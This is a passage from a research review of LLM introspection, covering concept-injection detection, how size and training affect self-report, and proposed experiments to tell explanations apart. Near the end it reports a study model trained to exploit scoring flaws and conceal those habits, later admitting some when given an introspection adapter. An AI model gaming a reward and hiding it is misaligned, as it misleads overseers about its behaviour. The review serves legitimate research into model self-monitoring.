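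The trend in Gemma is weaker. It is clearest when the models compare strengths using abstract concepts, where the 2B, 4B and 26B models scored about 85%, 90% and 95% at their best settings. These scores are all close to the maximum, which left little room for a trend. The 26B model is also a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parameters, about 4 billion, for each token. The researchers count it as the largest by total parameters, but it uses about as many per token as the 4B model.

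### Three models in order of their layers

In the ten-word task of Zou and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter one. However, the models' averages rise with their number of layers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 36 | 48 |
| Layers above the injection | 31 | 32 | 47 |
| Names the right position, average over six sets of labels | 44.3% | 54.5% | 66.0% |
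| Names the right position, ordered digits | 71.6% | 48.3% | 84.2% |
| Names the right position, shuffled number words | 27.2% | 57.5% | 39.0% |
| Answers "none" with no injection, average | 62.8% | 89.4% | 87.8% |

This result fits the depth hypothesis, but three models are too few to be good evidence for it. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so a property unrelated to introspection would have a one in six chance of ranking them in the same order as their scores. Someone who tried six such properties would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one that matches.

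The relevant layer count should be the number of layers above the injection. Llama and Qwen have almost the same number, because the researchers injected at layer 0 in Llama and layer 3 in Qwen, yet their averages are ten points apart. Gemma has 15 more layers above the injection than Qwen, but its average is only about ten points higher.

The models' ranking also changes with the labels. When the ten words were labeled with ordered digits, Llama scored 23 points higher than Qwen, and scores rose with parameter count. With shuffled number words as labels, the smallest model did best and Gemma fell below 40%. The injections were the same across these versions, so much of the variation must come from how well each model handles the labels.

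To account for false alarms too, we can average the localization score with the rate of correct "none" answers. This gives Llama 53.5%, Qwen 72.0% and Gemma 76.9%. The models are still ordered by number of layers, but Qwen now trails Gemma by 5 points instead of 11.

Qwen, Llama and Gemma come from three companies that used different training data, tokenizers and post-training. The models answer this task with the router heads they use for ordinary multiple-choice questions, so a family that is better at those questions has an advantage. The researchers also picked the layer, strength and concepts that suited each model best. The comparison therefore measures how well each model does under favourable conditions, and differences between them could have many causes.

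### Larger open-weight models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* covers a much bigger step in size, from Gemma 3 27B to Qwen3-235B. Hahami and colleagues describe its result as a distributed circuit about 70% of the way up both networks. That is around layer 43 of 62 in Gemma, with 19 layers left, and around layer 66 of 94 in Qwen, with 28 left. If this is right, the circuit seems to have moved up with the size of the network, so most of the larger model's extra layers come before the circuit and only the rest can act on the state that forms there.

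The agreement in relative depth doesn't show which model reports more accurately. Gemma's detection rate of 38.2% falls within the 4% to 54% range that Lederman and Mahowald found for Qwen3-235B at different layers. The two studies used different concepts and scored answers differently, so the models can't be ranked by these rates.

Qwen3-235B is larger than Gemma only by some measures. It is much deeper and has far more parameters in total. But it is another mixture of experts and uses about 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than Gemma's 27 billion. Its residual stream is also narrower, with a width of 4,096 compared with 5,376. Anyone making the strong claim would have to specify which measure of size counts.

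Results across many open-weight models are no clearer. In *Introspection or entropy*, a small Qwen model had the highest net signal and a much larger Qwen model had the lowest, though neither number is good evidence about introspection.

In the December 2026 replication across many models, Shiller also examined how the accuracy of a model's answers relates to its idea of itself, because an assistant that has learned to say it has no mental states may deny an injection for that reason alone. This would distort comparisons between model sizes if companies trained larger assistants to deny mental states more or less firmly than smaller ones.

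Shiller concludes that such complications generally undermine the case for introspection, assuming that we shouldn't presume current training is likely to produce it. Someone who did expect training to produce self-monitoring might read the same messy results as signs of an ability that is still unreliable, but would still find little evidence that it improves predictably with model size. Shiller also grants that only developers can test the models most likely to introspect, so the weak claim remains open.

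### Knowing what one knows

The idea that self-knowledge improves with scale predates concept injection. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models assigned reasonably well-calibrated probabilities to their answers when the questions listed the options in a suitable format. A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. The researchers also fine-tuned models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question.

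There is a simple reason for calibration to improve as prediction improves. Pretraining penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If an answer is right with frequency p and the model gives it probability q, the average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The expected log loss is smallest when the probability q that a model assigns to an outcome equals the true probability p. With p = 0.8, the loss is 0.50 for q = 0.8, 0.69 for an uncertain q = 0.5 and 0.93 for an overconfident q = 0.99. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for noticing a vector injected into its activations, so there is less reason to expect this ability to improve with scale as calibration does.

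Researchers measure calibration by reading probabilities off a model's output. The model makes no statement about itself, so this isn't introspective report. Asking a model to predict whether it knows an answer is closer to self-report, but the model may be able to do this by classifying the question. It could learn that questions about small villages are harder than questions about capital cities, which an outsider could also learn.

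According to Lindsey's review of this literature, Lin and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words, and its calibration carried over moderately well to new kinds of question. Cheng and colleagues built datasets of what a particular assistant did and didn't know, and used them to teach it to decline questions it couldn't answer. These results show that models can learn the limits of their knowledge, though perhaps only by recognising familiar topics, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with names.

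*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* finds that recent frontier models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and use it to make decisions. How well they do this depends on whether a question needs facts or reasoning and whether it is multiple-choice or short-answer, partly because each model has its own threshold for acting as if it knows. Two models with equally good information about their knowledge could make different choices because one is more cautious, so ranking models by their performance on one format could rank them by caution instead of self-knowledge.

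### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on facts about its own behaviour and asked it to predict how it would respond to new questions. For example, it might have to predict whether it would choose the wealth-seeking option if asked whether to charge customers for software updates. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which they took as evidence of privileged access.

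Lindsey summarises an earlier study by Laine and colleagues, in which several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, predicted their own outputs somewhat well. But all of them were only marginally above chance when they had to predict which of two decision rules they would follow in a situation that fitted both equally well.

The main reply to Binder and colleagues came from Song and other researchers, in a separate paper from the one on sampling temperature. They argued that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and no model resembles another as closely as it resembles itself. These invented numbers show the difference:

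| Model making the prediction | Similarity to the target | Accuracy if only similarity matters | Accuracy with privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another family | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Close relative | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| The target itself | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The target makes the best predictions in both cases. In the third column, accuracy rises by four points for every ten points of similarity, and the target's 60% fits that trend. Only a score above the trend would suggest something more than similarity, and Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

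Lindsey's view lies between the two. He accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to what he is willing to call privileged access to their own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think it shows that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. A model can predict its answer to a hypothetical question by starting to work out the answer, without representing anything about how it does so. Naphade and colleagues designed Introspect-Bench partly because existing tests often fail to separate introspection from this kind of simulation and from general knowledge.

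Self-prediction scores are also a poor basis for comparing sizes. A model that picks the cautious option 90% of the time can predict itself with 90% accuracy by always answering "cautious". If larger models behaved more consistently, their scores would rise even if they introspected no more accurately. The standard of Song and colleagues requires comparing the model's predictions of itself with those of an outsider using no more computation. This comparison would have to be repeated at each size because larger models are also better at predicting other models.

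### The models of 2026

There is little public evidence about concept injection in the strongest current models, and the main detection results for Claude still come from Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's workspace study injected concepts into the newer Sonnet 4.5, but it tested only whether the model could name them. Its results can't be compared with those for Opus 4.1, which had to notice the injection before naming the concept.

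In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They recognised their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier or version. Variengien also had models estimate their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, an overall measure of capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, and recent models generally underestimated themselves. Models barely revised their estimates even when they could use the web and test themselves by writing code. Most of the revisions happened because models worked out when their training data ended and assumed they must have been released after that.

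These were quick experiments, and they don't test introspection in the sense used here, because a model's version number and its score on an index aren't states that form in its activations as it reads a question. Variengien suggests that models form their self-image largely from what they have read about earlier models. If so, this kind of self-knowledge could stay poor, or get worse, as models become more capable and resemble their predecessors less.

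### What else changes with size

A larger model differs from a smaller one in several ways that could each affect its score, and they would produce different curves.

| What changes | Why scores might change | Expected curve |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | More room to notice, judge and describe a state | Rises until the steps fit, then levels off |
| Width | Less interference between concepts | Rises smoothly, even with the same number of layers |
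| Training data | More text about minds, models and perhaps these experiments | Follows release date more than size |
| Post-training | Changes willingness to report and the threshold for doing so | Jumps up or down between models of the same size |
| Understanding the prompt | The model grasps what the question asks | Stays at chance in small models, then climbs quickly |
| Tolerance of injection | Answers stay coherent under a stronger push | Rises where scoring requires coherent text, or covers many strengths |

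Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so a rise in accuracy needn't come from depth. Llama 8B, for example, is a third wider than Llama 3B and has only four more layers. In a residual stream of d numbers, two random directions of length 1 have a typical dot product of about 1/√d. If 100 other concepts are active at strength 1 in random directions, a head or neuron that reads the "bread" direction picks up noise of about √(100/d), which is 0.22 for d = 2,048 and 0.11 for d = 8,192. Quadrupling the width halves the noise, so the same injection stands out twice as clearly with no extra layers. This calculation is a simplification, because real concepts don't point in random directions.

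Training differs between model sizes even within a family. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B partly by pruning the 8B model and training the results to imitate larger models. Training differs more across generations. The training data for a model trained after late 2025 may include text about concept injection, which could help the model understand the question or simply teach it what a successful answer sounds like.

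Understanding the prompt could produce most of the Llama trend by itself. Suppose all three models have equally good access to an injection and would locate it 90% of the time if they understood the task, but guess among the five sentences when they don't. If the 1B, 3B and 8B models understood the task on 0%, 65% and 97% of trials, their scores would be

- 1B: 0 × 90% + 1 × 20% = 20%
- 3B: 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 20% = 65.5%
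- 8B: 0.97 × 90% + 0.03 × 20% = 87.9%

These almost exactly match the scores Hahami and colleagues found at the best setting, although the models in the example monitor themselves equally well. The shares are invented to fit, so this doesn't show that understanding the task is the cause. But a 1-billion-parameter model may well struggle with any question about a numbered list, and fine-tuning on this task raised its average above the 8B model's. Prompts also have large effects at a fixed model size, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found when they added an explanation of introspection.

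The effect of tolerance depends on how researchers set the strength of the added vector. Hahami and colleagues used the same fixed vector lengths for every model. If one model's residual stream has length 5 and another's has length 50, a vector of length 10 is twice as long as the first and a fifth as long as the second. An average over fixed strengths may therefore compare a heavily disturbed model with one that has barely changed. Scaling the vector to the stream, as Zou and colleagues did, corrects for stream length but not for differences in how much disturbance a network can absorb.

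Tolerance matters most in Lindsey's test, where a garbled answer counts as a failure. Suppose two models detect an injection only at strengths above 1.5, but one becomes incoherent at 1.8 and the other at 4.5. The first model would fail at strengths 1, 2 and 4, while the second would pass at 2 and 4, even though their detection thresholds are the same. Opus 4.1 did best at strengths 2 and 4 and became incoherent at higher ones. Its lead over the smaller Claude models could therefore be partly due to its ability to stay coherent with a foreign vector in its activations.

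## How training changes accuracy at a fixed size

Training a single model further avoids most of the problems of comparing models of different sizes, because it changes the weights but not the number of layers or the width of the residual stream. If accuracy rises a lot, the number of layers can't have been keeping it low before, although it may still limit how much training can improve it.

### Preference training

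The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B published a copy of the model after each stage of training. They pretrained the model, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate example answers. Next, they used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The last stage was reinforcement learning.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests all four copies with injected concepts. The first two often claimed to detect an injection when there was none, and they did no better than chance at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one. DPO was the first stage after which false positives fell to about 0% while some true detections remained. At one setting, net detection (the detection rate minus the false positive rate) was −11.5 points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after DPO.

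For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer])

An answer's gain is how much its log probability has risen since DPO began, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Suppose the preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3. The bracket is then 2 − (−3) = 5, and the loss falls from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.47. If both answers have gained 2, the bracket is 0 and the loss is still 0.69, because it depends only on the difference between the two gains. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone would reduce its own loss in the second case, because the preferred answer has become more likely.

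To find out which part of this matters, the researchers took the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning and trained it in different ways on 5,000 of OLMo's preference pairs.

| Further training | Net detection (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
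| Imitating the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between the better and worse answers in each pair seems to be essential, and it has to consistently favour the better one. The subject matter makes little difference. Training on only the multilingual pairs gave +14.9, and leaving out any one subject still gave at least +8.3. The pairs are ordinary preference data, so OLMo learned to report injections without being trained on any.

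The negative scores mean that these models said yes less often when there was an injection, which is odd because a model with no information about injections should score zero. One likely reason is that the grader counted garbled replies as failures to detect, and only injections garble replies. If so, the difference in what the models could detect is smaller than the 28-point gap between DPO and imitation. DPO also did little to improve naming. The model reported an injection and named the right concept on 7.0% of injection trials after DPO, and on 4.6% after imitating the preferred answers.

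DPO alone does not reproduce the full effect of post-training. When the researchers applied it to the base version of Gemma 3 27B, net detection reached only +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's own post-trained model. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, suggests that size doesn't make up for the wrong post-training. It tentatively attributes Lindsey's result to Anthropic's particular post-training, applied to very large models, rather than to post-training in general. Lederman and Mahowald did find that the same Llama model detects injections, but it usually named the wrong concept, and Lindsey's test requires the right one.

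### Locating noise without being able to report it

The base model's failure seems puzzling given another result from OLMo. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They either added random noise or applied *dropout*, which sets random entries to zero and scales up the rest. Neither has a meaning that the model could name. At suitable strengths, all eight models tested (8 to 36 billion parameters) could find the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Within a range of strengths, the models could still answer other questions, such as which sentence was about animals, so they weren't simply choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

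OLMo's base model could already do this almost perfectly when the researchers compared only its scores for "A" and "B" and ignored other answers. But when they showed it a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it, its accuracy was at chance.

When a prompt contains two sentences and states that one is disturbed, the model can compare them. With a single sentence, it needs an estimate of its normal activations. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a disturbance raises an internal signal by 2, and that the signal varies with a standard deviation of 1 between sentences in the same prompt and 5 between prompts. Both sentences in a prompt share the variation between prompts, so it cancels when the model compares them, and the model picks the disturbed one 92% of the time. On the yes-or-no question about a single sentence, that variation doesn't cancel, and even the best threshold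 gives only 58% accuracy.

That can't be the full explanation, because very strong noise should stand out anyway, and the base model's answers didn't respond to it. The base model apparently had a signal it could use to choose between sentences but had not learned to connect that signal to the word "yes". OLMo learned the connection during supervised fine-tuning, at least for noise, and then said yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO then made it say yes less often, with or without a disturbance. It also said yes less often to questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, but not to questions whose answer was clearly yes. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raised the model's threshold for saying yes without making it less sensitive.

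Raising the threshold can increase net detection as well as reduce it. In the earlier example, where an injection raised a signal by one standard deviation, a threshold of 0.5 gave a net detection of 38 points. A threshold of −2 would give only 2 points, because the model would answer yes on nearly every trial. OLMo's threshold may have been similarly low before DPO, when it produced many false alarms. But a change in threshold alone can't turn negative net detection positive, so for injected concepts, either DPO changed more than the threshold or garbled replies had pushed the earlier scores below zero.

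The ability to locate noise also took a long time to appear. OLMo was at chance for most of its first stage of pretraining and improved only in the last few checkpoints Fornasiere and colleagues tested. Earlier checkpoints could already answer simple comprehension questions about other pairs of sentences without added noise. OLMo had 64 layers throughout. Training changed how those layers used the information, as it did with the injections that a probe could locate before OLMo could.

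### Existing ability or greater willingness

Some interventions raise detection so much, with so little training, that the model must already have had most of what it needed. Bringing out an ability that a model already has is called *elicitation*. Elicitation can work by making the model more willing to report, rather than better at detecting.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that weakening the refusal behaviour of Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. This is close to what a lower detection threshold would do by itself. If the signal is normally distributed, the two higher rates imply that injection raises it by about 1.8 standard deviations. A model with the same signal but a threshold high enough to detect only 10.8% of injections would produce a false positive about once in 900 trials, so its measured rate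 would usually be 0%. The calculation ignores differences between concepts, but it shows that the result doesn't require any gain in sensitivity.

The additional reports were also nearly as accurate as the original ones, with the model naming the right concept in 43% of its detections before the change and 38% after it. So on many trials where Gemma had denied an injection, it could have named the concept, although the vector may have helped by making the word for that concept more likely.

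In a second experiment, the researchers used DPO to train five post-trained models to prefer answers that affirm having internal states, or something that plays the same role, over answers that deny it. The models then detected more injections, with few false alarms. Training them to sound emotional led to many false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect. These results also suggest that denial suppresses true reports. OLMo gained least from the training to affirm internal states and from having its refusals weakened, which fits the finding that its reluctance to say yes applies to questions in general, not just those about itself.

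#### One vector for every trial

The researchers trained a single *bias vector*, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the output of one MLP on every trial. They used 400 concepts to train it to make Gemma answer "yes" and name the right concept after an injection, and answer "no" otherwise. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised Gemma's detection rate by 74.7 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

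The vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it can't contain any information about which trials have one. If everything above it were linear, it could only move the threshold. Let r be the direction that the answer depends on, v the injected vector and b the bias vector. The injection then changes the answer by

r · (h + v + b) − r · (h + b) = r · v

and b drops out. But MLPs are not linear. Suppose a neuron is active only when its input exceeds 5, and an injection raises that input from 1 to 4. The neuron stays silent either way. If the bias vector adds 3, the input rises from 4 to 7, and the neuron now responds to the injection. No weight has changed, but a difference that stopped at this neuron now reaches the layers above.

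The bias vector seems to have done something of this kind as well as lowering the threshold. It raised detection to at least 75% with no false alarms on control trials. At the sensitivity estimated above, a threshold low enough to reach that detection rate would cause false alarms on about 13% of control trials. The comparison is rough because the estimate comes from injections at strength 2, and stronger injections are easier to detect.

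The researchers conclude that the vector mainly makes the model's reports more assertive and amplifies existing components. The vector helped even when they injected concepts in layers above the one where they added it. However, the trained model relied less on the main gate feature and more on features in later layers, so it wasn't simply using the old circuit at a lower threshold. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The original model already had the information and nearly all the machinery, but it could not have produced these reports without some change to how its neurons responded.

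Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without changing the model. Fornasiere and colleagues showed models sentences labelled "dropout" or "noise" and asked them to label another. Most improved as the number of examples grew, and three averaged over 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo stayed near chance. Qwen3-32B learned less well when the researchers swapped the two labels, which suggests that it already had some link between the words and the disturbances they describe.

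### A small model overtakes larger ones

Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models directly on the localization task, a method they call *introspection fine-tuning*. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained the model to give that sentence's number. About 2,000 examples raised the 1B model's accuracy from chance to well above the 8B model's, averaged over all layers and strengths tested.

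| | Before training | After training | Tested layers also used in training | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 6 of 6 | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 6 of 10 | 40.4% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 6 of 11 | 37.6% |

A 16-layer model that had seemed unable to locate injections needed only suitable weights to do so. This is strong evidence against a fixed minimum size for the task.

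The 1B model's lead after training is not good evidence that it became better than the others. The researchers trained with injections only at layers 0 to 15, which covers the whole 1B model but about half of each larger one. The last column shows what each model would score if it matched the 1B model on the layers used in training and guessed on the rest. This difference in coverage accounts for roughly three quarters of the lead. The larger models could also locate injections perfectly at their best settings before training, so only their averages had room to rise.

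The vectors and layers used in training also mattered. The 1B model reached only 14.9% accuracy when trained with random vectors instead of concept vectors, and 28.2% when trained with injections only at layer 3. The model seems to have learned to detect a certain kind of change across many layers, not just any disturbance.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger. When the training also required the 1B model to name the concept, its average on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so most of this gain came from the model no longer tending to choose the wrong sentence. But its accuracy at its best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some of the transfer is real.

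### What a trained detector learns

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to detect whether a concept had been injected and to name it, then tested them on 121 new concepts. None of the models falsely detected an injection in unaltered trials.

| | Layers | Detection before | Detection after | Names the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 64 | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
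| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 30 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The number of layers predicts these scores poorly across model families. The 28-layer Qwen model almost matched the 80-layer Llama model and detected twice as many injections as the 32-layer Llama model. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model did better. Llama 3 8B can also score higher than it did here. In a separate test of injection layers, it detected 88% of injections at the same depth.

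The researchers also give a reason why detection should be easy to learn. If ordinary activations vary as a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the best detector for a known vector v is a single weighted sum, and its signal-to-noise ratio is

α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where α is the injection strength. For example, a push of length 2 has a ratio of 2 along a direction where activations normally vary by 1, but only 0.5 where they vary by 4. One layer could compute such a sum. The harder part is subtracting the activation that the context would normally produce, which this model takes as given.

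#### Turning towards one direction

In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers tracked each injected concept's effect through the layers by subtracting the activations of a run without the injection. They averaged these differences at the last layer to get one shared direction, then measured each concept's cosine similarity to it. This similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection to about 0.75 at the last layer. The differences for "anger" and "London", for example, start out pointing in different directions and gradually become more aligned.

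A single linear map, fitted to 140 concepts, predicted the difference at the last layer for new concepts with a similarity of 0.85. When the researchers added the predicted difference at that layer, the model reported a detection about 50% of the time, as it did after a normal injection. When they added the original concept vector there instead, the model reported a detection 33% of the time, slightly less often than with no injection.

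Part of this convergence is inevitable. A model that answers "yes, I detect" to every injection must end up with similar activations just before that answer, and the predicted difference for "anger" strongly promotes the word "yes". The gradual rotation is more informative because it suggests that many layers contribute, rather than one detector. This roughly matches the depth hypothesis's account of the components, although the layer counts above don't predict the scores.

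The original Gemma model rotates injections in a similarly predictable way, but towards a direction that doesn't trigger reports in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training redirected an existing computation. That is plausible, but the rotation is weak evidence of self-monitoring before training, since almost any network will transform a change to its activations in some fairly regular way.

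The trained detector also recognizes only a narrow range of vectors. It caught 96% of vectors computed with two close variants of the researchers' method, but at most 9% from three methods whose vectors pointed in other directions, and no random ones. Training had included random vectors with "no" as the right answer, so the model was partly doing what it was trained to do. Other models could locate random noise, which shows how much training affects what a model treats as an injection.

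### Size still matters after equal training

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found that size matters even with the right training for a different kind of self-report. They made many copies of a model and trained each to have its own quirk, such as bringing tidal pools into every conversation. They then trained one small set of additional weights, an *adapter*, that made each copy describe its own quirk when asked, and tested it on copies that had not been used to train it.

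With the same adapter training, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size, so testing only untrained models would have hidden the difference. The result doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the larger model has both more layers (40 rather than 28) and a residual stream five times as wide.

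Training can also close a gap between models of different sizes. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), the study in which Plunkett and others gave GPT-4o random preferences, also tested the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Before training in self-report, the correlation between stated and actual preference weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Afterwards it was 0.74 and 0.75, though causal bypassing could explain either model's reports.

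### Whether training one report improves others

If a model has a general module for self-report, and practice at detecting injections strengthens it, other kinds of self-monitoring should improve too. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested this in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, using two versions of Gemma 3 27B. They trained one only to say whether there was an injection and the other to name the concept as well. They kept the injections weak and confined them to the prompt so that the injected vector would not directly cause the model to output the concept's word in its answer.

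After training, both versions detected every injection of a new concept, with no false alarms. The second also named the right concept 84.6% of the time. The first, trained only on detection, named 2.6% of concepts, compared with none for the original model. When trials with nothing to detect were included, the first version's accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 25.9% before training.

Neither version became significantly better at controlling its activations when told to think, or not to think, about a word while copying a sentence. They also seemed no better at using a concept without naming it. Asked whether an injected concept was a living thing, the detection-trained version answered "living" for popes and husbands but also for concrete and spears, as the original had. The version trained on naming sometimes named the concept instead of answering the question, giving "champions" when asked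 for the opposite of champions. Each of these questions was tested with only six concepts, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that detecting injections may have little to do with whether a model represents itself. Some of their tests are harsh on the general-module view, because a monitor could get better at reporting thoughts without getting better at controlling them. The failure to transfer from detection to naming is stronger evidence against that view, since both are reports about the same injected vector. It also agrees with the evidence from untrained models that detection and naming depend on different mechanisms.

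Training might also have bypassed a general module instead of strengthening it. Gradient descent adjusts whatever weights reduce the loss most quickly, and a detector for one kind of vector may be the quickest solution. The models learned the task in less than one pass through the data, and earlier versions with smaller adapters were more likely to say yes to unrelated questions during an injection. The experiment therefore shows that a model can detect injections perfectly without using a general monitor, but it doesn't rule out that Gemma has one.

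The effects on behaviour fit this picture of an isolated detector, since a signal the trained models could report did not help them correct their answers. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed models towards wrong answers, the trained models gave those answers more often than the originals did. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong injections left the original models incoherent while the trained ones stayed fluent. Damage from the training itself may also have contributed, as it cut Gemma's score on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%.

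Transfer is much better between reports of the same kind. The adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained on one set of quirks also worked on models from other research groups. One of these models had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in a scoring system, and to conceal those habits. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 of 52 habits, up from 2, but never mentioned their shared aim of scoring well. The narrow-circuits hypothesis predicts this pattern of broad transfer within one kind of report and little between kinds, though no one has yet tested whether an adapter trained on quirks helps a model detect an injection.

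## Experiments that would separate the explanations

If training a model on one kind of self-report does little to improve others, that is only weak evidence for narrow circuits, because training can create a new detector and leave an existing monitor unused. Better tests would disable components of a model without training it further, move injections between its layers, or compare models that differ only in depth, because the hypotheses predict different results for these tests.

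| Test | Dedicated module | Narrow circuits | Depth | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: disable the components, test other tasks | Other tasks hardly change | The task that shares the circuit suffers too | Whatever matters for self-report matters for much else | In part |
| Generality: disable the components for one kind of report, test the rest | Every kind fails | One kind fails | No small set matters much for any kind | Barely |
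| Double dissociation: remove self-report alone, then a matched task alone | Both are possible | Possible only if the two tasks share no circuit | Damage follows difficulty, so neither is possible | One half |
| Equal parameters, different depths | Similar accuracy once both models have the module | Differences vary by kind of report | The deeper model is more accurate on all kinds | No |
| Layers left after the injection | Accuracy drops sharply past the module | Each kind of report has its own cut-off | Accuracy falls gradually | In part |
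| Internal changes against matched text | The model tells them apart for many kinds of state | For a few kinds | Better with more layers left | In part |
| Training on interventions | Practice on one signal helps with others | Gains stay with the trained signal | Gains depend on the layers available | In part |

### Specificity

Researchers can test whether the components behind a self-report are also used in other tasks by disabling them and giving the model unrelated questions. Some questions should have "no" or "none of the above" as the right answer, because Gemma's gate features also promote ordinary negative answers. Others should ask for something in the text, such as the third word of a list, because the router heads also help with multiple-choice questions. A general benchmark would detect broader damage. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type would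 show how much damage to expect from any loss of that size.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a test like this on six ordinary tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Their measure was

specificity gap = drop from disabling the task's own circuit − average drop from disabling other tasks' circuits

If self-report fell by 30 points without its own circuit, and by 5, 10 and 15 points without the circuits for retrieval, addition and negation, the gap would be 30 minus the average of the other three drops, or 20 points. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, the average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on how the researchers found the circuits. For circuits made of single MLP neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Features from a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons in the one model where the researchers tested them.

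A group of heads that fails the specificity test may still be as specialised as the heads behind any other skill, and gate features could pass just because they are small units. Researchers can conclude little from the gap for self-report until they compare it with the gap for ordinary tasks, using units of the same size. The comparison with heads is also imperfect, because much of the circuits Li and Subramani found consisted of whole MLPs.

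Circuits also often overlap. According to Li and Subramani, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a circuit in GPT-2 Medium for working out who receives something in a sentence shared 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for questions about coloured objects. The two tasks may use the same procedure, but Li and Subramani point out that nearly every task might need those heads.

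*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reset the gate features to their values from a run without an injection, which made Gemma deny more injections. An ordinary question has no injection to undo, so the researcher has to choose a value. Fixing the gates high would produce extra "no" answers to almost any question, and fixing them at zero would produce extra "yes" answers, but neither result would show that the gates normally decide ordinary questions. A fairer test is to inject a concept while asking the ordinary question, see whether the answer shifts, and then check whether resetting the gates shifts it back.

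Anthropic's workspace study came closest to the full test. It disabled heads that carry reportable content and found little effect on ordinary text. No one seems to have run the test on the gate heads or gate features.

### Generality

A test of generality needs at least four kinds of self-report from one model: whether a concept was injected, which sentence received noise, whether the model meant to write a prefilled word, and how confident it is in an answer. The researcher finds the components that matter for each report, then disables one set at a time and measures all four reports.

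Components that handle the answer's format could look like a general module. If all four questions asked for a digit, the heads that pick digits would matter for all four. Each question should therefore be asked in several formats, and only components that matter in every format should count.

Disabling components and measuring the damage is safer than only comparing lists of components, because the lists depend on the search method. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the resulting circuits shared 23% of their combined components. Circuits for two different tasks, found with one of these methods, shared 56%. Someone who used a different method for each self-report could easily conclude that the reports have nothing in common.

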